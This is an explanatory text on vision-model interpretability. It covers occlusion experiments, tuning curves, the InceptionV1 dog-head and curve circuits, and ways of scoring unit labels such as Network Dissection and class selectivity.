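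One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The channel it activated most strongly responded to the dog's face, and covering the face with a square lowered both that channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", so it could evidently recognise the ball too.

In the other two photographs, the strongest channel and the class score depended on different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the channel responded to lettering on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the channel responded to faces, while the class score depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many channels at once. An occlusion map of a class score is therefore poor evidence about any one hidden unit,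 and a researcher studying a unit has to record that unit's own activation.

The experiment was partly a check on another of their methods, which projects a channel's activity back onto the pixels. Covering the region the projection highlighted made the activation fall sharply, as they had hoped. But the experiment tested only the strongest channel for each of three photographs, so it cannot show how often the two methods agree.

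Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether covering the same part of different dogs has the same effect. In each of five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part. For every pair of photographs, they scored how often the resulting changes in a layer's activations had opposite signs, so a lower score means a more consistent effect. In layer 5 the scores were 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts. The layer therefore seems to represent a left eye in a similar way for different dogs. In layer 7 the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the later layers distinguish breeds.

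### How much of the image a unit really uses

A unit's theoretical receptive field follows from the network's design, but most of that area may have little influence on the unit. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to measure how much of it matters. They studied two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as bedroom and art gallery.

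For each unit, they selected the photographs that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They covered part of each one with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels and moved the patch three pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 altered copies per photograph. They then shifted each map of the drops in activation to put the position of the strongest activation at the centre, and averaged the maps. The table gives the average width of the resulting fields in pixels.

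| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, ImageNet network | Measured, Places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

In the last pooling layer, the measured field has only about 13 per cent of the theoretical area. One likely reason is that central pixels reach a unit by more routes than those at the edge. With one 3 by 3 filter on top of another, the central pixel of the 5 by 5 field has nine routes to the unit, compared with one for a corner pixel. The measured sizes may be too small, because an 11-pixel patch can miss a region that matters only when more of it is covered.

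Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the relevant part of each photograph. They showed online workers 60 cut-outs per unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark any that didn't fit it. In each layer, about 60 per cent of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the cut-outs.

Of the 256 units in the ImageNet network's last pooling layer, 15 detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. The same layer of the Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, although its training labels named only scenes. Another 115 units in that layer did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these may represent textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning. Calling the units "detectors" overstates the evidence, since the workers saw only the images that activated each unit most.

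The number of units per object in the Places network had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the object was the most useful one for recognising a scene category, and 0.54 with how often it appeared in scene photographs. This supports the idea that ImageNet classifiers have many dog units because they must tell breeds apart, and not only because their training photographs include many dogs.

### Exaggerating what is already there

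A program can also change a photograph to raise the unit's activation, rather than remove something from it. Gradient ascent from a photograph tends to fail. Without constraints, it adds animals and ornaments everywhere, as in DeepDream. If the pixels must stay close to their original values, the changes are too faint to see.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a compromise, which penalises changes to the activations of an early layer instead of changes to the pixels:

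x* = arg max [a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖]

Here x₀ is the original photograph, f gives the early layer's activations, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The program adjusts the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, and averages over 16 random versions at each step.

A penalty on pixel differences does little to prevent a faint pattern from spreading over the whole image. Early layers contain edge detectors that amplify such patterns, so a penalty on differences in those layers' activations penalises the patterns more heavily. In the experiments with InceptionV1, this concentrated the changes on details that were already important. Penalising differences in a late layer's activations worked less well and allowed distorted shapes, because very different images can have similar activations there. The whole picture changes if the penalty weight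 λ is too small, and almost nothing changes if it is too large.

The network had classified a photograph of archery equipment as a chainsaw. In the accentuated version, the orange-tipped arrows looked more like a chainsaw's handle and the grey shafts more like its blade. An image optimised from noise would show a typical chainsaw, but not how the arrows resembled one. Accentuation also gives a different result for each photograph, so it can show several forms of a feature. It uses no image generator, which could add realistic objects, but objects already in the photograph remain.

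An accentuated image can still mislead. When the researchers maximised the school bus output from a photograph of an iguana, the iguana acquired bus-like features, although the original photograph had strongly suppressed that output. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change, so the size of the change does not measure how much of the feature was present. *Feature Accentuation* recommends showing the changes only where a separate attribution map shows that the original photograph excited the unit. The map must use the same scale for many photographs, because otherwise the strongest spot in even an irrelevant photograph will look bright.

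The researchers also compared the activations that different images produce throughout the network. Images grown from noise correlated weakly with photographs of the same class, while accentuated images correlated more strongly with those photographs than the photographs did with one another. This is encouraging, but the penalty keeps the early activations close to those of a real photograph, so it accounts for part of the correlation.

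The evidence that accentuation helps people is weaker. In a test on unusual photographs that excited a unit, participants predicted which of two similar photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with top-activating photographs and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but its standard errors are about five percentage points, so the 2.5-point gap between accentuated images and top-activating photographs is hard to distinguish from chance.

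### Tuning curves

A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to a particular property can vary that property and plot the unit's activation against it. Neuroscientists call the result a tuning curve. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that a flat curve means the cell's response does not depend on the property, and a peak means the cell is selective for a particular value. The researcher has to guess the relevant property first, so a unit with a flat curve for orientation may still respond to colour.

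The simplest alteration is rotation. *Curve Detectors*, a study of a family of InceptionV1 units, rotated photographs that excite the ten curve units in block 3b. As a photograph turned away from one unit's preferred orientation, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose. This is good evidence that the units detect the same feature at different orientations.

Photographs allow only a few such changes, so the researchers also drew curves. Some simple drawn curves activated unit 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response depended on the curve's orientation but tolerated a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Many of the photographs that most activate the unit show clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector.

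Drawings also helped test whether the unit responds to any shape whose lines have the right orientation, rather than specifically to curves. Angles excited it most when they resembled its preferred curve, and rounding off the corner raised the activation further. The unit responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* treats these edges as curves with an infinite radius. In earlier layers, some curve units also responded, more weakly, to their preferred curve turned by 180 degrees, which would be easy to miss when looking only at top-activating photographs.

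Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve with a point every 20 degrees may therefore look much smoother than the unit's real behaviour, so it is worth sampling more finely and repeating each point with slightly shifted drawings.

Researchers can also compare different systems by showing them the same stimuli. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tests AlexNet's units with 362 shapes from earlier experiments on V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex. *Curve Circuits* (2021) uses drawn curves to compare InceptionV1's curve units with hand-built ones. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

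A dog's head is much harder to draw than a curve. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering one from a 3D model at different angles, which keeps the lighting and background constant. But if the rendered head has smooth plastic skin and the unit needs fur, the unit's response will be low at every angle. A researcher should check that at least one rendering excites the unit about as much as a real photograph before concluding anything from how the response changes with angle.

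### When the unit responds to the patch

The edge detector from the first section gives zero on a plain white wall, but it fires when a grey square on the wall creates a boundary from bright to dark. The occlusion map then shows a negative drop there, even though the square covered nothing the unit responds to. The square's borders can also lower the activation of a unit in a later layer, which makes an irrelevant region look important.

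Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured such effects on the class predictions of a ResNet-50. When they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the original content. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. These results are for class outputs, but the hidden units that produce those outputs must be changing too. A single patch should disturb the network less than dozens of scattered squares.

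One remedy is to soften the patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) used masks with gradual edges and tried filling the hidden part from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes inpainting, which fills the gap based on its surroundings. It also helps to put the same patch on parts of the photograph that should be irrelevant. If covering an empty lawn lowers the activation by 2, a drop of 2.5 from covering the dog's eyes is little evidence that the unit needs the eyes.

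The colour of the patch can hide an effect. Unit D needs a dark spot where the nose is, so a small black patch over the nose may leave its activation near 8, while a white one lowers it. Filling the region with its own average colour has the same weakness, because the average colour of a black nose is black. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring hidden regions, and average colours hid less information from the classifier than any single colour did. They hid even less in smaller regions, which are more uniform.

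Jain and colleagues tested eight colours for covering parts of an image with LIME, a method that hides many combinations of regions to estimate how important each region is. For the ResNet, the regions LIME picked out with different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections did. A drop in the unit's activation that occurs with black, white, grey and blurred patches is therefore much better evidence that the unit needs the hidden region than a drop that occurs only with grey.

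A more elaborate approach fills the gap with plausible content. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, sampled ten possible versions of each 10 by 10 patch, based on the pixels immediately around it, and averaged the network's responses. Among the hidden channels of InceptionV1, they found one in block 3a that depended mostly on animals' eyes and another that depended mostly on the background.

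The method gives little weight to anything the surroundings predict, which would be a disadvantage for a fur detector like 4a:143. If part of a dog's flank were removed, the method would fill the gap with something close to fur, and the activation would hardly drop even though fur excites the unit. Covering the area with a plain patch works better in that case.

The size of the patch also affects the map. A 10-pixel patch cannot hide a face 100 pixels wide, so the map may be almost blank even if the unit's activation depends on the face. A patch that covers half the photograph lowers the activation in many positions without locating the cause. Zintgraf and colleagues found that even single pixels had measurable effects, but the maps were hard to interpret until they used larger patches, and very large patches made the maps blurry. A reasonable approach is to start with a patch about as large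 as the suspected feature, then repeat the test at half and double that size.

### Either feature, or both

Suppose a unit responds fully if it detects either eyes or a nose:

a = 8 · min(1, e + n)

where e is 1 if the eyes are visible and 0 otherwise, and n is the same for the nose. The activation is 8 for an uncovered face. It is still 8 with only the eyes covered or only the nose covered, and it falls to 0 when both are hidden. A map made with one small patch would be blank, as if the unit ignored the face. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of this form to show that a saliency map has the same problem, since the gradient is also zero when both inputs are present.

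Real classifiers can behave like this. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise an object, but removing that patch did not reduce the network's confidence. Methods that search for the smallest sufficient region can miss other regions that would also be sufficient. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test with two equally sufficient patches, in which one such method usually credited only one of them.

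Shitole and colleagues divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and systematically searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90 per cent of VGG's confidence. For 80 per cent of the photographs, ten squares or fewer (about a fifth of the area) were enough.

It is less clear how often a photograph has several separate sufficient regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two when regions are not allowed to overlap. But in their breakdown, 79 per cent of the photographs have only one, which would put the average closer to 1.2. Even by that breakdown, almost a fifth of the photographs have at least two.

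The obvious safeguard is to cover more than one region at a time. With 49 squares, a program can easily test all 1,176 pairs, but not all of the roughly 560 trillion possible combinations. Shitole and colleagues therefore added squares one by one, keeping only up to 15 of the most promising sets at each step.

Zhou and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, repeatedly removing whichever piece lowered the class score least until the network gave a wrong answer. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedroom photographs. Applied to the invented unit, their procedure could remove the eyes without lowering the activation, after which removing the nose would lower it from 8 to 0.

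Other units respond only to two features together, so covering either one removes the response. To test MAIA, an AI system that runs experiments on units, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built some artificial units that responded to either of two features and others that needed both. One kind responded to trains or musical instruments, and another responded to a dog only if there was also a leash. Covering the leash would stop the dog unit from responding, but a leash alone would not make it respond. Covering a feature therefore tests whether the unit needs it in that photograph, and the researcher has to show the feature without the other to find out whether it is enough.

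### Images unlike the training photographs

Ordinary training photographs rarely contain a floating grey square, so the unit's response to one may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet on photographs with half the squares missing, and its predictions became more stable. But retraining also changes the hidden units, so the researcher is no longer testing the original unit.

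Vision transformers offer a better solution because they can process an image with some patches left out, so no fill colour is needed. When Jain and colleagues removed patches this way, the transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. InceptionV1 cannot skip parts of an image because its filters need a complete grid of pixels.

A generative model can also edit the photograph. For example, MAIA can add antelope horns to a horse and measure the unit's activation again. It can also generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to see whether the unit responds to bow ties on both. *LINE* (2026) describes a similar test that removes only the object named in a unit's label. In the published examples from a ResNet50, including one with a barometer, the activation fell. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025)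 describes a system that tests its conclusion on images with and without the suspected feature, and looks for a new explanation if the results disagree.

Edited photographs look more natural than photographs with grey squares, but it is harder to know exactly what has changed. A model that removes a ball may also redraw the dog's mouth or smooth its fur. Comparing the two versions pixel by pixel will reveal the larger unintended changes, and removing an unrelated object of similar size shows how much the editing itself affects the unit. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA tends to favour its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from too few images. To reduce this bias, they let MAIA pass images to a fresh copy of the underlying AI model, which describes them without access to the earlier results.

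## A worked case: the dog-head units of InceptionV1

The photographs that most strongly activate unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 show dogs' heads. Olah's talk on reverse-engineering networks, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, uses this unit to show that such photographs don't settle what a unit detects. The unit might detect only snouts, and the crops would still include the rest of the head because its receptive field is large. Or it might detect a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

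### What the pictures of 4b:409 show

An optimised image helps to distinguish these possibilities. Gradient ascent should produce snouts without eyes if the unit detects only snouts, and a patch of fur without a face if it detects only fur. The image for 4b:409 combines a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly like a head, so Olah concludes that the unit detects something more like a whole dog's head.

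Photographs are still necessary, because an optimised image can be unlike anything the network normally processes. *Zoom In* describes a dog-head unit whose optimised image has an impossible geometry. Photographs confirm that real dogs' heads also excite the unit, whichever way they face. It calls the two kinds of picture together "quite a strong argument". The optimised image shows what causes the unit to fire, and the photographs can reveal something else that excites it in practice.

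The ordinary optimised image of the fur detector 4a:143 also resembled a dog's head, so generating a diverse set of optimised images would be a useful check on 4b:409. Another useful check would be to cover the eyes in a few of the photographs that activate 4b:409 most. Its activation should fall if it detects heads, but hardly change if it detects snouts.

### How the network assembles a dog's head

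The weights leading into a unit are a different kind of evidence about what it responds to. A small grid of weights links each pair of channels. A positive weight on the left of the grid means that the lower unit excites the upper one when it is active slightly to the left, and a negative weight there means that it inhibits it. If researchers already know what the lower units respond to, they can read the grid as a rough map of where those features should appear.

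A circuit is a group of units together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues traced one for dogs' heads across four layers of InceptionV1. In the first three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. In the last layer, both pathways excite some of the same units, which therefore respond to heads facing either way.

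The connections are also spatially organised. Some units in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and head detectors excite them only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, left-facing heads excite the final unit over an area that extends from the centre in one direction, and right-facing heads do so over an area that extends in the other. The snout can therefore end up at about the same point in both cases. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show how the weights flip between the two directions in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They also found mirrored pairs of snout detectors, as well as some dog-head units that respond to short snouts and others that respond to long ones.

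A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the strength of the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = ReLU(l − r)
right = ReLU(r − l)
head = left + right

A dog facing left might give l = 1 and r = 0.2, so left is 0.8, right is 0 and head is 0.8. A dog facing right gives the same value for head. A jumble of parts from both kinds of head, with l = r = 1, gives 0. A unit that simply added l and r would give 1.2 for either dog and 2 for the jumble.

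The real circuit is less strict, because eyes, snouts and fur also influence the later head units by more direct routes that bypass the two pathways. Even so, the circuit surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have used something much cruder, such as a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

### What the weights add, and how they can mislead

Pictures would hardly distinguish the circuit from that cruder alternative. The top-activating photographs for both kinds of unit would show real dogs' heads, because jumbled heads are rare in ImageNet. An optimised image shows what excites a unit but little about what inhibits it. The inhibition is visible in the weights, and it can be tested. If the simplified version is roughly right, a left-facing and a right-facing head laid over each other should excite the final unit less than either head alone.

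Weights can also mislead, especially when researchers multiply them across several layers to see how an early unit affects a much later one. This calculation leaves out the ReLUs in between. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a unit that detects the boundaries of objects. It responds to fine detail on either side of a boundary, as long as the other side is smooth. Fine detail therefore excites it by one route and inhibits it by another, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

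The simplified dog circuit has the same problem. Without the ReLUs,

head = (l − r) + (r − l) = 0

so the parts of a dog's head would seem to have no influence on the dog-head unit.

Each unit also has many small weights that researchers rarely examine. Voss and colleagues do not know how much these weights matter, but they suspect that the secondary meanings of polysemantic units may depend on them. The circuit evidence also depends on the pictures, because researchers usually identify the lower units by their optimised images. A wrong label in one layer therefore leads to a wrong reading of the weights in the next.

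Changing the network avoids part of this problem. *Zoom In* announced a plan to test the account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, and Olah reports one such experiment in a talk. Without the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is persuasive because general damage should affect left-facing animals just as much. But Olah describes the result in only one sentence. A full test would compare the error rates for animals facing each way, and repeat the comparison after ablating other units in the same layer.

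### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues set out their standard of proof using an easier case, the ten curve units in block 3b of InceptionV1, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* later gave the details. The table lists the seven arguments and how far the same researchers applied each one to the dog-head units.

| Evidence | Curve units | Dog-head units |
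|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Carried out | Carried out |
| Photographs from the dataset | Carried out, from strong to weak activations | Carried out for photographs that excite the unit |
| Artificial images | Carried out with drawn curves | Proposed, using a 3D model of a dog's head |
| Turning photographs until a related unit takes over | Carried out | Proposed only in general terms |
| Weights leading into the unit | Carried out | Carried out in outline |
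| Later units that use it | Carried out | Partly: the left and right units feed the units for both directions |
| Rebuilding the circuit by hand | Carried out | Not reported |

For dogs' heads, the natural counterpart to turning a photograph is mirroring it. A photograph that excites the left-facing unit should, once mirrored, excite the right-facing one. This experiment would take little work, much less than building a realistic 3D model.

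The weights of the curve units are unusually easy to read. A curve unit in 3b receives input from smaller curve units in 3a. The positive weights from a 3a unit with the same orientation form a curve across the grid, so the 3b unit responds when short pieces of curve lie all along the expected line. Units for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same line.

*Curve Circuits* tested this reading with a program that set the weights of an artificial network by rule, without copying them from InceptionV1. The program covered hundreds of units over five layers. The resulting curve units matched the originals well on drawn curves but worked less well with varied colours and textures, so the rules evidently left out something that the trained network had learned.

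### Counting what excites a curve unit

The work on photographs was also more thorough for curves than for dogs. *Curve Detectors* examined unit 3b:379, which is active in only 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, hand-sorted more than 800 images from every part of the unit's activation range without seeing the activations. The four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation, and images without a curve.

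The strongest activations came reliably from curves, but most of the images that activated the unit did so only weakly. *Curve Detectors* therefore measured how much each group contributed to the unit's average activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 100 image patches, 20 on another 10, and zero on the rest. The 10 strong activations are an eleventh of the nonzero ones, but they contribute 200 of the total 300.

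By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the activity of 3b:379. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and responses to noisy images. For each image, the researchers checked this by optimising a picture of the 3a activity that had excited the unit. Many images that Cammarata had sorted as containing no curve turned out to have a faint one. After looking at hundreds of curves, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer trust his judgement of subtle cases.

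This check is not entirely independent. Many of the 3a units that excite 3b:379 are also curve units, so a picture optimised for them will tend to contain a curve even if something else in the photograph activated them. The figure of 55 per cent is probably too low, but by how much is unclear. It also comes from one of the most carefully studied units in any classifier. To get a similar figure for 4b:409, someone would have to sort hundreds of photographs at every level of activation, including many in which the unit barely responds.

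### From edges to balls

The same research produced labels for units throughout InceptionV1. The table gives some examples.

| Layer | What some of its units respond to |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Edges, contrasts between two colours |
| Second | Edges, whichever side is darker |
| Third | Lines, corners, very small curves |
| 3a | Larger curves, small circles and eyes, changes from fine to coarse detail |
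| 3b | Object boundaries, parted fur, whiskers, crude small heads |
| 4a | Spirals, fur, the tops of cups and pans |
| 4b | Dogs' heads |
| 4c | Cars, as windows above wheels |
| 5a | Balls of several kinds |

Some labels required a judgement about what kind of thing the unit detects. Unit 4a:406 seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle. *Curve Detectors* cites it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since it could be called a detector of tilted circles or of crockery. The activation of unit 3b:372 correlates with cats in photographs, but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

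*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. The photographs that excite one of them include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The researchers had not expected such units, so they are less likely to have seen this pattern through wishful thinking than they would be with dogs.

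To see how the network builds these units, the researchers split the units' incoming weights into two main components. One component responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and each unit combined them in a different spatial arrangement. The next layer uses the units' output mainly to find object boundaries, because a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. Of the 20 units in 3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

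In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had already described another unit that detects something with no training label. Their program displayed the activations of a network much like AlexNet while a person moved about in front of a webcam. Channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer responded to faces. ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs contain them. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they give useful partial information about an image's class.

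The nine photographs that activated the face unit most strongly all showed people. The unit also responded to a cat and to lions, so a label based on those photographs alone would have been too narrow. The live display was useful for exposing such mistakes because the researchers could change the distance, pose and lighting and immediately see whether the unit still responded.

### How much recurs in other networks

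If independently trained networks developed the same units, a label established in one network would be a good first guess in another. Olah and colleagues found curve units and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1. They also saw similar low-level units in networks trained on images of places instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence "anecdotal" and leave open whether such units are typical.

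They also warn that matching activations are not enough to show that units in different networks detect the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Convincing evidence would require researchers to characterise the units in each network and then find the same pattern of weights connecting those units.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes close to this for one family of units, which it reports in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In AlexNet, the ResNet and InceptionV3, the weights leading into these units again split into a component for fine textures and one for coarse textures. Networks with quite different designs therefore seem to develop the same kind of unit in the same way.

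*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a broader search, in which researchers compared five image-recognition networks with three image generators, using 1,600 generated images at a time. Two units counted as a match if each was among the other's five best matches, a looser rule than the one Dravid and colleagues later used. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including noses, ears and outlines. One published set comes from images of the Briard, a breed of dog.

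Correlation is a weak basis for labelling these units too. One shared unit was active on a hat, but images generated to excite it showed that it responded to the colour red. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks, and the number of matches did not rise steadily with network size, so the matching procedure does not produce the shared units by itself. But shared units make up a smaller fraction of larger networks, so most labels in a large network will not carry over to a single unit in another.

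Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might exist in biology too. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes cells in mice whose receptive fields have two parts. According to the Bernstein Network, a neuroscience organisation, the two parts prefer different spatial frequencies. These cells only partly resemble the units in InceptionV1, because one part responds to textures in general and the other only to a precise arrangement, which is not how the units work.

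*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that units in the fully connected layers of object classifiers respond alike to left and right profiles of faces, as do cells in one face-selective area of the macaque brain. The final units of the dog-head circuit behave in much the same way. This similarity does not show that other networks or monkeys have two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, because the evidence for the dog-head circuit comes from InceptionV1 alone.

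### How well the label fits

Some parts of the label "dog-face neuron" are better supported than others. The optimised image for unit 4b:409 and the photographs that activate it most both show dogs' faces, which is good evidence that dogs' faces excite it. The optimised image also makes it unlikely that the unit detects only snouts or only fur. "Head" is a safer word than "face", because the pictures do not show whether the unit responds only to faces seen from the front.

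The evidence that little else excites a dog-head unit is much weaker. In the AlexNet-like network of Yosinski and colleagues, channel 2 of the fifth convolutional layer responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its nine top-activating photographs contained no flowers. Yet flowers on a blanket shown to a webcam also excited the channel. The optimised images showed traces of this second response, which supports using them alongside photographs, but a researcher who expected a dog could easily have overlooked those traces.

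Even for curves, Olah and colleagues conclude only that any second kind of stimulus must be uncommon or have a weaker effect. Without a count like Cammarata's, even that conclusion would be premature for 4b:409.

The best evidence on whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs comes from related units. In the circuit, units for left-facing and right-facing heads feed later head units, and the ablation suggests that the network relies on one of the right-facing units. The ablation affected "animals", so the ablated unit may help recognise more than dogs. Neither result shows how removing 4b:409 itself would affect dog classifications.

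Researchers also chose most of the published examples by hand. Olah and colleagues picked some of the curve and colour units in their diagrams because their weights were especially clean. Yosinski and colleagues selected their main figures for variety and readability, and chose their regulariser settings after reviewing 300 random combinations. But they also published an optimised image for every channel in the convolutional layers, so readers can judge the ordinary cases.

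Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The 10,000 figure is about twice the channel count in the first section, presumably because it includes narrow intermediate layers and outputs. The first five layers have 1,056 units, so the estimate implies that the team understood about a quarter of the units in later layers. The dog-head units are in these later layers, and the published ones are probably easier to label than a unit picked at random from the same block.

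## Scoring a label against data

Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check the label of one curve unit. Nobody can do that for thousands of units, so researchers also use scores that a program calculates from a unit's activations on labelled photographs. A unit can do very well on one of these scores and badly on another, because each of them leaves out part of its behaviour.

### What each score leaves out

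For most of these scores, the unit counts as firing on a photograph if its activation exceeds a threshold. In the table, μ is the unit's average activation for photographs of the class in the label, and μ′ is its average for all other photographs.

| Score | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top images | Share of the most activating photographs, often 60, that show the class | Every other photograph |
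| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′) | How activations vary within the class |
| Overlap with labelled regions | Area that both the unit and the label mark, divided by the area that either marks | Activations below the threshold |
| Recall, or hit rate | Share of the class's photographs on which the unit fires | All other photographs |
| False-alarm rate | Share of all other photographs on which the unit fires | The class itself |
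| Informedness | Recall minus false-alarm rate | How rare the class is |

When the thing a label names is rare, the label can have high informedness but low precision. The invented unit from the first section fires on 90 per cent of dog photographs and 10 per cent of others, so the label "dog" has an informedness of 0.8 in any collection. But if dogs are rare enough, most of the photographs the unit fires on show something else.

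Mean selectivity can give misleading scores. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) constructed two units that show this. The first responds to one photograph in a class of 100 and to nothing else, yet it gets a perfect score of 1. The second responds strongly to everything and slightly more to one class. It scores 0.06, although the photographs that activate it most all come from that class.

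Real units show similar conflicts. In fc7, the second hidden fully connected layer of AlexNet, unit fc7.31 has a mean selectivity of 0.94, but no class supplies more than 11 of its top 100 photographs. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so a unit can score high for one class and almost as high for another.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare units with regions of an image instead of whole photographs. They assembled a collection called Broden, in which people or programs had labelled the pixels of most images with nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts. The method scores a channel as follows:

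1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Set the threshold so that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for every concept.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked or labelled

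Both counts run over the whole collection. The channel takes the name of its best-scoring concept, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 5 of every 1,000 pixels and the label "dog" covers 20. If 4 of the 5 marked pixels lie on dogs, the IoU is 4 / (5 + 20 − 4) = 0.19. *Learned Features* shows a GoogLeNet dog channel with an IoU of 0.203, so most of the area that channel marks could lie on dogs despite the low score. But to reach the 0.04 cut-off, only about 1 of the 5 marked pixels in the example has to lie on a dog.

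The fixed 0.5 per cent also lowers the scores of large concepts. If sky covers 150 of every 1,000 pixels, a unit that marks 5 of them, all sky, has an IoU of only 5 / 150 = 0.03 and gets no label. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off did not alter how networks ranked. That supports comparisons between networks, but is little evidence of whether a particular channel is labelled correctly.

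Human raters also checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. They saw 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a label described most of them. Among units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in conv5, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. A unit may therefore lack a label because Broden lacks the right concept. *Learned Features* reports that 193 of the 512 channels in one VGG layer were unmatched, and some of those may respond to something as definite as a curve.

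### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues compared several scores on the same AlexNet units, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Unit fc6.1199 looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Its mean selectivity is 0.92, and monarchs appear in 59 of its 60 top-activating photographs (98 per cent), well above the 75 per cent that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues required of an object detector in 2014.

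But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 are less than 5 per cent of them. Another 72 monarchs give no activation, and the rest are spread over the range in between. A threshold high enough to exclude other things therefore misses nearly all the monarchs.

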